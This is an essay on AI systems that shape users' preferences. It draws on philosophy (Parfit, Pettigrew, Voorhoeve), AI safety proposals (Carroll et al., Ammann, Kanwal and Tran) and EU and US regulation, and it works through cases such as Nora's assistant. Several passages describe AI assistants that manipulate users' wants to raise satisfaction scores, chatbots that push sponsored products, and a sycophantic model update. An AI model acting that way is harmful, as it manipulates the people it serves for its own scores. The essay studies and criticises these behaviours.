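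The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, accepts only policies that are **unambiguously desirable**. A policy must do at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. From the policies that pass, the system picks one where no alternative does better by some of those preferences without doing worse by others. This permits influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome. But neither kind of help passes for Nora. The move fails because it scores 5 by the contented taste and inaction scores 8, even though Nora would have that taste only if the assistant gave it to her. Making her content fails because it scores 2 by her present taste and inaction scores 4. The assistant therefore does nothing.

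| Rule | Whose preferences judge | What goes wrong | Result for Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each moment | Converts Bob | Makes her content |
| Final | Hers at the end | Converts Bob even over one step | Makes her content |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Freezes wants, or drives Derek into poetry | Helps her move |
| Natural-shift | Those she would have had without the system | Drives Derek into poetry | Helps her move |
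| Constrained | Hers at each moment, with no influence allowed | Usually does nothing | Helps her move |
| Myopic | Hers now, for one step | Shows clickbait | Helps her move |
| Privileged | One set that somebody selects | Depends on the selection, and can still fail Derek | Depends on the selection |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every set she could come to have | Often does nothing | Does nothing |

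Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. Four of the rules would have the system help Nora move, which many readers will think is right. But all four give bad results in other cases, and that matters because a developer has to choose one rule for all users and situations.

Carroll and colleagues argue against hoping for a better ninth rule. Bob's case has the same mathematical structure, with identical scores, as the case of the AI personal trainer that nudges a tired user. Suppose we think that the system should leave Bob alone but that the trainer should nudge. No rule based only on the scores and how they change can produce both verdicts. The cases differ because one person has taken up exercise and the other has taken up conspiracy theories, and the scores don't include this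 information. In principle, developers could ask people for enough detail to tell such cases apart, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that they could do so in practice.

That leaves developers to choose between helping only where every possible self would agree and judging for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about the second option, since people help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it. They also acknowledge a limitation of their model, in which a person can score what happens in the world and what the system does, but cannot directly score a change from one set of preferences to another. Philosophers have paid more attention to preferences about such changes.

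### Parfit on lost desires and satisfied cravings

Parfit asks us to imagine that for fifty years his strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of the people who save it. He pays regularly into a fund for this. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If his desires count equally no matter when he has them, fifty years of wanting to save Venice may outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, although he no longer wants to pay and never will again.

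Most people would find this hard to believe, just as they would doubt that the adult Parfit had a strong reason to write poems because he had longed to at fifteen. But if a desire stops counting because it is past, we need some reason why future desires should still count, since the person doesn't have those now either.

Parfit treats desires differently when they rest on values or ideals. He borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, about a young man who values spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that if the young man thinks those later values are worthless, he cannot rationally give them the same weight as his present values and should give priority to the present ones. Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this, because someone who believes that a particular later view will be better justified has in effect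 already adopted it.

So it matters why Nora wants to move. If she believes that a home should have room for friends to stay, she has good reason to put that belief ahead of the indifference her assistant could produce in her. If she just fancies a second bedroom, she has less reason to put that taste ahead of the contentment she could come to feel without one.

A separate argument concerns wants that somebody creates and then reliably satisfies. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the same book, Parfit (1984) imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you always have one to hand. The desire is not unpleasant if you satisfy it within the hour, and the dose gives you no pleasure. You always mildly regret having become an addict.

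A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that Parfit's addictive drug improves your life. Suppose you satisfy one craving a day, each satisfied craving counts for 1, and your regret counts for −100 in total. You come out ahead on day 101, and your life keeps getting better from then on. Parfit finds this implausible. His case is a stronger objection to preference satisfaction theories than Galbraith's demons, because the supply of the drug always keeps up with the cravings.

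Parfit uses an example about pain to show that we can't fix the problem by ignoring every desire that a person would rather not have. Someone in agony has a strong desire to be out of that state, and would rather not have this desire. If we ignored it, we would have to conclude that the agony isn't bad for him.

Parfit's remedy is to count only *global* preferences, which concern a whole life or a part of a life considered as a whole. The addict has already taken the daily cravings into account in preferring a life without the drug, so we shouldn't count them again. Similarly, we would ask which of the two lives Nora prefers rather than add up her contented evenings.

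This works well for the addict because he would prefer a life without the drug both before and after the injection, but the contented Nora may have no regrets. Parfit does discuss choices that a person would be glad of either way, such as going to a party or staying at home to read *King Lear*. Being glad afterwards can't show that you chose the better evening, because you would have been glad of either choice. But Parfit thinks that reading gives you the better evening if you would be very glad to have read *King Lear* and only mildly glad to have gone to the party.

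We can apply this to Nora by measuring how much she would prefer her life to the alternative. If she moves, she prefers the result by 7 − 2 = 5 points. If she becomes content, she prefers that by 9 − 5 = 4, so moving wins narrowly. But if the assistant also taught her to dislike large flats, so that she scored one at 3 instead of 5, the second margin would rise to 6 and becoming content would win. The strength of later preferences is some evidence in a case like the evening with a book, but it is much weaker evidence when the provider can adjust that strength.

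### Pettigrew's weighted average

Another approach is to give every self a say. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a kind of group whose members are her past, present and future selves. He came to the subject while deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change what he valued. On his theory, the value of an outcome is

V = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

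where each U is the score that one self gives the outcome, each α is the weight of that self, and the weights add up to one. If the outcome is uncertain, the person averages V over the possibilities, using the probabilities she believes in now.

The choice then depends on the weights. If Nora moves, all her selves keep her present taste and V is 7. If she becomes content, V is higher than 7 only when the contented selves have more than 5/7 (about 71%) of the weight. If each of the next ten years counts as one self with equal weight, the contented selves have 90% of the weight, so the assistant should make her content.

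Pettigrew considers this kind of result a serious problem for equal weights and calls it the Stoic objection. Under equal weights, people will often have to change their values to fit the world, even when they could have changed the world instead. Someone living in an oppressive society, for example, could be obliged to learn to approve of the oppression when she might have fought it. Pettigrew finds that conclusion monstrous. In milder cases, he says, we accuse people who adapt in this way of having sold out.

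Pettigrew offers two considerations that can shift the weights. Past selves may deserve some weight if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. In his example, Blandine has spent years practising music and studying hard so that she could support herself as a musician. She then loses interest in music and wants to study physics, which her studying has qualified her to do. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable for her to give some weight to the selves who did the work, and he also argues that such benefits can create an obligation. Nora's six years of saving are a sacrifice of this kind. Counting them as six more selves with equal weight reduces the contented selves' share from 90% to 56%, which makes moving the better option under this weighting.

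We may also give more weight to selves whose values are close to our present ones. On this view, a provider that changes Nora more drastically also reduces how much her later approval counts. This part of the theory bears most directly on AI influence because it removes some of the reward for extreme changes. It works only if the weight falls fast enough. In the ten-year example without the past selves, moving comes out ahead only if each contented self counts for less than about 28% as much as the present one.

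Pettigrew doesn't think that rationality requires any particular weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this limits how much practical guidance his theory can give. She also questions the preference for nearby values. In the book, Fernando can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, although he expects that by retirement he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Favouring his present values gives the attractive answer that he should bind himself. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later, and by the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks we could reasonably give Fernanda's later values more weight because they are morally better. The theory allows this, but the judgement that they are better has to come from outside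 it.

### Voorhoeve on wanting to be a certain kind of person

Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* starts from the fact that people care about which preferences they have. He distinguishes *limited* preferences, which rank situations while a person's tastes and values stay fixed, from *extended* preferences, which rank situations together with the tastes and values she would have in them. Extended preferences are much like the unconditional preferences that Pollak thought welfare economics needed. Voorhoeve asks what happens when extended preferences change too.

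Voorhoeve's example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's values. Voorhoeve scores each life by comparing it with a gamble. A score of 0.8 means Paul would be equally happy to accept that life for certain or to take an 80% chance of the best life he can imagine and a 20% chance of the worst. As an artist, Paul gives his present life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. If he became a banker, he would give the banker's life 1.

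If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, turning him into a banker is an improvement, from 0.8 to 1. Paul the artist disagrees, but this standard ignores his interest in remaining someone who cares about art. If we judge everything by his preferences as an artist, the banker's life is worse. But once Paul is a banker, we would have to say that turning him back would benefit him, however firmly he objected. Weighting each set of preferences by how long he holds it doesn't help much. If he had been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, evening classes in art appreciation would count as good for him even if he saw no value in them.

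That last objection only partly applies to Pettigrew's theory, because it does not tie the weights to the number of years. But any theory that gives real weight to abandoned values will sometimes recommend things the person no longer cares about.

Voorhoeve also describes a person who ranks preferences only by how easy they would be to satisfy. Such a person could not be truly committed to a friend, a cause or a kind of work, because she would be willing to swap any of them for something less demanding. An assistant that makes Nora content because contentment scores well treats her as if she were this person. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* imagines a pill that makes a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but raises the well-being they experience over their lifetime. The essay suggests that taking the pill could be worse for someone who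 would rather honour those attachments.

Wanting to be content with less is reasonable. Pettigrew describes a man called Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and could come to do so by spending time with a livelier friend. If Nora were tired of minding about her flat and asked for help in minding less, her extended preferences would favour contentment, and the same conversations would be a service to her. The scores in the table would then be wrong, because being made content would no longer score 2 by her present taste.

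Voorhoeve proposes measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, because every way of using preferences either neglects a person's present interest in what she becomes or judges her later by values she has given up. The list includes health, leisure, wealth, developing one's capacities, and success in one's main endeavours. He adds the conditions that allow people to keep or develop the preferences they want to have. A common list can't exactly match everyone's view of her own good, but he argues that preference satisfaction can't either once preferences change. In Nora's case, the list counts against an assistant that undermines a project she has spent six years on, or that makes it harder for her to hold on to an aim she wants to keep. It doesn't settle whether a second bedroom is worth the money.

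### Where they agree

None of these writers thinks later satisfaction is enough to justify changing someone. Carroll and colleagues reject final reward because it permits almost any influence, and Voorhoeve rejects judging Paul the banker's life only by the banker's values. Pettigrew returns to Parfit's point about the party and *King Lear* in a chapter on the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I'll do it". A person may be glad whichever option she takes, and this reasoning leaves out what she wants now. Nora's later approval of her flat is therefore not enough to justify the assistant's influence on her.

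They also refuse to give a person's present preferences permanent authority. People learn and grow up, and if we held them to what they wanted at twenty, we would count most of that learning and growth as damage. Parfit comes closest to favoring present preferences, but only for desires that rest on values, and he doesn't suggest that those values still bind a person who has changed her mind for good reasons. Voorhoeve adds that coercion or interference with a person's thinking may discredit her later view, so we also need to know how her view changed.

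Finally, all of these rules require a judgement that satisfaction scores do not contain. Carroll and colleagues must judge which influence is acceptable, Pettigrew how to set the weights, Voorhoeve what belongs on the list, and Parfit which desires rest on values. Providers often present preference satisfaction as a way to avoid such judgements, but when their systems change people's preferences, choosing a rule involves making one.

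Alice's case is still unresolved. Her first request resembles another of Parfit's cases, which Pettigrew retells. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, signs away the land he will inherit to the peasants who farm it. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he makes his wife promise never to let him cancel the gift, even if he begs. Years later, he asks her to let him cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man is in an important sense no longer the person she made the promise to, and so cannot release her from it.

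Alice's assistant is in the wife's position, but a request for fast food may not show that Alice's values have changed at all. Economists often describe temptation as a brief change of preference. Pettigrew argues that the person usually keeps her values while an urge interferes with acting on them, which would explain why tempted people feel torn. If that is happening to Alice, refusing her serves values she still holds. But if she has thought about it and decided that she would rather enjoy her food than live by a strict diet, refusing holds her to values she has given up. Asking her again the next morning, when she isn't hungry, could help the assistant tell which is true.

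## Which changes of wants are legitimate, and can rules enforce the difference?

Someone might come to love jazz by going to concerts or by joining a cult. Her tastes before and after could be the same in both cases, yet most people would object to the cult. A change of preferences can therefore seem wrong because of how it happened, whatever the person ends up wanting.

The AI safety researcher Ammann defends this view in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays, and in a 2023 conference abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argues that human values are malleable, that only some changes to them are legitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence these changes. AI can therefore wrong people both by causing illegitimate changes and by blocking legitimate ones.

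Ammann uses "legitimate" much as political philosophers do, to describe procedures. An election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins. She judges the process because a person whose values have changed would judge the result by the new values.

### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

In Ammann's main example, Daniel falls asleep at a concert he goes to with a friend who loves jazz. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa is also indifferent to jazz at first. She joins a cult that venerates jazz, and the cult uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it too.

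Daniel and Elsa both now love jazz, so the difference in legitimacy can't lie in the taste itself. Ammann attributes it to self-determination, which is how actively the person took part in the change and how easily they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have stopped after any concert. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then weakened her ability to leave.

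Daniel did not need to know beforehand what loving jazz would be like. Ammann borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea that people can act on an inkling of a value they do not yet fully grasp. Without some such idea, it would be hard to explain how anyone could sensibly try to acquire a taste.

A third character, Finley, has a feed that fills up with videos about the joys of jazz. Within weeks Finley is obsessed, reading books about jazz and going to concerts. Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and the company behind the feed was mainly pursuing revenue, but it did nothing like what the cult did to Elsa. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nora's case is similar. She can turn off her assistant any evening, but she never decided to start preferring reality shows and may not have noticed the change.

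So the test is clear about cults and self-improvement, which few people needed a test to judge, but unclear about the most common kind of AI influence. It is also unclear about ordinary social influence. People who start a new job or join a new group of friends often absorb the values of those around them without deciding to. If that made a change illegitimate, most people would have few legitimate values. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, which avoids this conclusion but leaves open how much self-determination is enough.

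### Keeping someone from changing

Ammann argues that a provider can also wrong people by giving them only what they already like. She compares this to a society that systematically prevents people from pursuing interests that might change them, which most of us would call authoritarian. She also adapts an argument from John Stuart Mill, that people have often been mistaken about what is valuable and should therefore keep some room to change their minds.

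An AI system can reduce that room without forbidding anything. Ammann's explanation builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse". Once people express a value as a number, they pay more attention to what the number measures and less to everything else. A school that judges pupils by their grades may stop noticing intellectual curiosity, and is then unlikely to discover that grades don't measure it.

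Ammann expects AI to make this worse because it pursues a stated goal more thoroughly than people do. A human recruiter may read an unusual application and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities, while a system that applies the old criteria will give it a low score. Ammann also imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant matches its suggestions to his existing values, he may never encounter the hobby that would have changed them.

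It is less obvious that the assistant has wronged George. A bookshop that sells only crime novels doesn't broaden its customers' tastes either, and nobody blames the owner, because they can go to other bookshops. The complaint is stronger against a provider that controls most of what a person sees.

### Hidden influence and unwanted wants

Franklin and colleagues distinguish wanting to have certain preferences from wanting to acquire them in certain ways. They call the second kind preference-change preferences. Nora might want to enjoy slow films again but object to an assistant using subliminal messages to bring this about.

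Franklin and colleagues draw on several accounts to separate permissible change from manipulation. The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to hidden influence because it leaves people unable to understand why they have their preferences. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The economist Richard Thaler criticises "sludge", which steers people in the influencer's interest and against their own.

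These accounts can disagree. A default setting that gets employees to save more for retirement serves their interests but influences them without their noticing. An honest and open sales pitch for an overpriced sofa engages the customer's judgement but mainly benefits the shop. Franklin and colleagues favour influence that is free of manipulation, serves the person's interests and helps with her own goals. A company that earns money from people's attention would find it hard to meet all three conditions. Disclosure alone would not be enough, since "Sponsored" labels did little to weaken the chatbots' sales pitch in the book experiment.

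In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that feeds can fail people even without changing what they want. On his account, being authentic partly means acting on desires one endorses, and behavioural data reveal very little about which desires those are. A feed that relies on clicks and viewing time will therefore often serve desires that people would rather not have. By this standard, Nora's assistant was already failing her on the first Sunday she wished she did not want the next episode.

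Brown also thinks feeds can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". The recommendations prompted her to ask herself a question, and she did not simply defer to them.

The same process can mislead people. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and distances herself from her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts only because of her neighbourhood.

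Brown therefore wants recommenders that people can control and that explain their choices. He recognises that these aims can conflict with self-discovery, because if House had specified everything she wanted to hear, she would probably never have seen the playlist. He suggests that the system tell users which group it has matched them with and ask whether they want more of what that group likes. This would give Finley a chance to take part in the change.

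### A cap on how far AI may move someone

Kanwal and Tran accept that any system people use often will influence their preferences, and they propose limiting how much. They compare the person's preferences under the system's policy, π, with her preferences under a baseline policy, π₀, such as minimal intervention. If θₜ stands for her preferences at step t, the gap between the two is

Δₜ = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

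Here E is the average over the ways things might turn out, and d is a measure of the distance between two sets of preferences. The system must stay within two limits:

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

Δₜ ≤ δ_max, at every step t

Kanwal and Tran intend B to limit the total influence and δ_max to limit its speed.

As a numerical example, we can measure Nora's taste by the share of easy programmes she would like. Without the assistant, this share would stay at 0.50. With the assistant, it rises by 0.02 a month for five months and then stops. The limits are δ_max = 0.10 and B = 0.30.

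| Month | Taste without the assistant | Taste with the assistant | Gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The assistant breaks the limit on the total in month 6, although Nora's taste does not change that month. The formula counts the gap again at every step, so B restricts how long a change lasts as well as how large it is. Even with a steady gap of 0.01, the total would reach the limit in 30 months. A short craze for reality shows could therefore add less to the total than a slight but permanent improvement in Nora's taste.

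The other limit restricts how far Nora's taste can be from the baseline at each step, not how fast it changes. Her taste could jump from 0.50 to 0.60 in a single month, or swing from 0.60 to 0.40, without breaking it. A speed limit would restrict how much the assistant changes her preferences from one step to the next. A limit of 0.02 a month, for example, would allow the gradual rise in the table but neither jump.

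Averaging can also hide influence. If an assistant were equally likely to move Nora's taste to 0.30 or 0.70, her average taste would still be 0.50 and the gap would be zero, even though the assistant was certain to change her taste a lot. Measuring the gap for each outcome before averaging would give 0.20.

These faults look fixable, and Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch. They also combine the cap with other constraints, including one that forbids a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences. That constraint would matter for persuasive chatbots, because the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

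### Where the tests run into trouble

Good teachers and therapists also change people in ways those people could not have foreseen. A six-year-old doesn't choose to go to school and isn't free to leave. Ammann says she still needs to test her account against parenting and education. She could extend it by considering whether a process leaves people better able to direct their later development, as learning to read usually does and joining a cult usually doesn't. But then the test would depend partly on how people turn out, not only on the process.

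An easy way to stop is not always desirable. Someone who checks into a rehabilitation clinic may want the staff to make it hard for her to leave during the first week, much as Alice wanted her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. Ammann accepts that her test will rule out some good changes, such as making everyone peaceful at the press of a button, unless the button somehow gave everyone a say in the process. But she thinks abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

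Later approval can't show that a change was legitimate, since Elsa may well be grateful to the cult. Kanwal and Tran separately require "reflective endorsement", but they judge it by the person's final preferences, so it has the same weakness as the final-reward rule that allowed a system to convert Bob. Brown's standard is vulnerable too. If Nora's assistant spent a year describing her reality shows as well-earned rest, she might stop wishing that she watched fewer of them. Her desires would then be in harmony, but only because the assistant had removed her objection. Approval is more convincing if people give it before the change, or after some time away from the influence and with a clear account of how it worked.

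The cap depends on comparing Nora with how she would have developed without the assistant, which nobody knows. A company could keep a random group of users off the assistant, as Twitter did with its algorithm, and compare averages. This could show that the assistant changes people in general, but not how much it changed Nora. How people develop without the assistant may also be a poor standard. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing a system with no intervention could protect preferences rooted in addiction or discrimination, and they suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one instead.

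The verdict can also depend on which measure is used. The share of easy programmes Nora prefers might rise by only 0.05, well within the limit on each step, while the longest film she is willing to sit through falls from three hours to 90 minutes. A company that chose its own measure could pick one that made its product look harmless.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Lawmakers can't observe self-determination directly, so they regulate things that are easier to check, such as techniques, product features and warnings. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general ban on illegitimate influence. The 2021 draft, which Franklin and colleagues quote, prohibited subliminal techniques that distorted people's behaviour and caused physical or psychological harm. In the final text, Article 5(1)(a) also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".

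The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The distortion can be either the technique's objective or its effect. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

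This wording would cover an AI system that treated someone the way the cult treated Elsa. It fits Nora's case badly, because her assistant has not deceived her, there is no single decision to examine, and any harm has built up over hundreds of evenings. The chatbots that sold sponsored books might also fall outside the ban, since choosing a slightly less suitable book is hardly significant harm. A regulator would also face the baseline problem, because the law requires comparing what the person decided with what they would otherwise have decided.

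### Off switches for addictive design

European proposals from the autumn of 2026 deal more directly with slow influence. The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The European Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. As of the next day, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had yet to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament is likely to be receptive to the general idea, since it called for legislation against addictive design in December 2023 (European Parliament, *Digital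 Fairness Act* briefing).

The proposal treats manipulation more strictly than addictive design. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using an app on consecutive days, and certain interactions with AI. Companies could mostly keep these features if they gave people a way to turn them off, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on the draft, adds that the off switch would extend to AI that simulates a human relationship to keep people talking.

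Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also defines continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then apply to a company that holds someone's attention without selling them anything.

In Ammann's terms, an off switch protects a person's ability to stop but gives her no part in starting. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that the Commission rejected the idea partly over concerns about business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies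 made refusal tedious and people blamed the law.

The default matters a lot for someone like Nora, who is usually too tired in the evening to change a setting. Evidence on whether people would use an off switch is mixed. In the digital addiction experiment, most people who were given a tool to limit their own use did so, but they had joined a study and received the tool directly. Brown cites research showing that users of ordinary platforms often see little point in the controls they already have.

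The American technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category. It says the Commission could not cite clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "excessive" use might also cover books and television. But people can have trouble controlling a habit without having a recognised disorder, and the digital addiction experiment found that many do. ITIF's objection is stronger for particular features, because that experiment could not show which of them cause the habit.

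The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the act's measures would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time. The Chinese report puts the expected cost to companies at €678 million a year. These forecasts cover the whole act, including subjects such as subscriptions and influencer marketing, so they provide little evidence about the off switch. Randomly giving some users the switch and others an opt-in would be much more informative, especially if researchers also tracked what people came to want.

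### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

American states have begun to regulate AI companions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires a similar disclosure where a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Both laws require operators to have procedures for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

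An early version of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging greater use. Legislators removed this provision before the bill passed. The final law therefore addresses some serious dangers and deception about what the chatbot is, but does little about operators' incentive to make people want more of the chatbot.

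The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots gives reason to doubt that the reminders would prevent attachment. Participants knew they were talking to AI, and their daily conversations were far too short for a three-hour reminder to appear. The reminders may still help people who talk for hours at a time or who have begun to forget that they are talking to AI.

### What companies tell their own models

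AI companies can set stricter standards than the law does and apply them to influence that no regulator would notice. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom we return to because the friendship adds something to our lives. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for computer code may not want to learn to write it, for instance, but if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should also help them find support elsewhere. The constitution also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

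OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. In October 2025 the company added a section on real-world ties. The section directs its models to support people's connections with others and discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the AI.

These rules are closer to Ammann's and Brown's concerns than the state laws are, because they cover dependence that involves no deception. But the same company writes the rules, trains the model and largely judges the result. The constitution's standard of reflection also has the weakness described earlier, because what Nora would endorse on reflection may change after a year of talking to Claude.

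OpenAI's release of a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is clear evidence that a written rule is not enough, because the company's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy. The Model Spec also describes how a model should behave in conversation, which does not stop OpenAI from treating return visits as a sign of success when it chooses between finished models.

Anthropic could use the study by Sharma and colleagues as a baseline, since its conversations date from the month before the company published the constitution. Repeating the study on later conversations would show whether potentially distorting conversations had become rarer, but it would be hard to credit the constitution for any drop because the models and users would also have changed. For a better test, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with the rules on engagement and dependence and one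 without, and randomly assign people to use one of them for several months. They could then compare what the two groups wanted, including how willing they were to stop using the model.

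## Would a future in which AI meets everyone's wants still be a good one?

Many hopes for AI rest on a picture of a world in which machines produce nearly everything and people live as they please. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill call the view behind this picture "easygoing liberalism". Easygoing liberals care that people can live the lives they want and don't much mind which lives they choose. So they think material abundance and individual freedom are more or less enough for a future to go very well.

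Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" to go with this view. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. They can join many different groups and cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer.

An easygoing liberal would call this future at least "mostly great", meaning that it scores more than 0.5 on a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best future we could realistically achieve scores 1. Someone who scores a future at exactly 0.5 considers it as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. A world could miss this demanding standard and still be far better than ours. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that common-sense utopia meets it, but they don't deny that such a utopia would be wonderful.

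They mention that society might keep "early 21st century human" values and miss the progress that long reflection would bring, or that values might end up "drifting into worthlessness". But most of their doubts concern other matters, such as population size, the treatment of digital minds, theories of wellbeing and the ownership of resources in space.

They suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, so that a low score on one makes the overall value low. Suppose a future scores 1 for happiness, 1 for freedom and 0.2 for how worthwhile people's wants are. The product is 0.2, although the average is 0.73. An easygoing liberal would reply that the third factor doesn't belong in the calculation, because nobody is entitled to judge the worth of other people's wants. This reply is much more convincing if people's wants are their own than if a provider has spent decades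 shaping them.

### Three meanings of "everyone gets what they want"

Suppose that by 2126 nearly everyone spends their free time with AI companions, rarely sees a friend, and is delighted with this. Whether everyone has what they want depends on whose wants we count and at what point in time we consider them.

If we judge by **today's wants**, the answer is probably no. After 28 days of talking with an AI, about three-quarters of participants in the study described earlier still preferred to have personal conversations with a human. Like initial reward, this standard gives a provider nothing to gain by changing what its users want.

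But judging the future by people's current wants would also have been a disaster at most points in the past. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and other cruelties, and that even the victims often didn't see these as wrong. An AI system that served the wants of people in 1700 would have helped to preserve these practices. Today's wants also give little guidance about things nobody has yet experienced, and feeds and chatbots have already had years to influence what people want.

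If we judge by **what people want at each later time**, 2126 is a great success. Judging this way respects the people who have to live there. But by this standard, a world where AI companions became so good that people knowingly chose them is no different from one where people lost the patience for friends. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people might engineer their own preferences, and those of their children, until they were highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". A provider with an incentive to influence people's preferences could do this for them.

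The problem is harder for people raised with AI companions from childhood. Pettigrew could give weight to what Nora's past selves preferred, and Voorhoeve could ask what kind of person she had wanted to become. But someone born in 2110 who grew up with AI companions never preferred human friends, so she has no earlier preference to weigh against her current one.

The remaining possibility is to judge by **what people would endorse on reflection**. Given good information and plenty of time, the people of 2126 might decide that they had lost something. But they would probably reflect with the help of AI, perhaps with the same companions they were trying to assess.

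People who reflect on what they want might also end up disagreeing with each other. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. Superintelligent AI could let each person explore billions of lines of thought, but their conclusions would still depend on where they began, how they chose to reflect and which AI advised them. An AI provider could therefore influence what people endorse without telling them anything false.

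### An AI that follows values it can also change

Some writers on AI safety worry that human values could go wrong even if engineers made AI do what people want. Suppose they built systems far more capable than any human that sincerely try to serve human values. Because those values change over time, the systems keep their understanding of them up to date.

Suppose also that AI has made values easy to alter, through persuasion tailored to each person, drugs that raise or lower particular appetites, gene editing, and devices that connect directly to the brain. People's values then direct what the AI systems do, which in turn changes those values.

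A feedback loop like this could settle down, and values would stop changing. It could push values further and further in one direction, as when members of a movement compete to be the purest. It could also make values swing back and forth, as fashions do, or wander without limit.

A society's values can drift to a point that would have appalled its people at the start, even if people approve every step. Suppose that the values move one unit a year in a random direction, and that people happily accept a change of one unit but would be appalled by values more than five units from their own. In a random walk, the typical distance from the start after n steps is √n, so the society's values are typically five units from where they began after 25 years and ten units away after a century.

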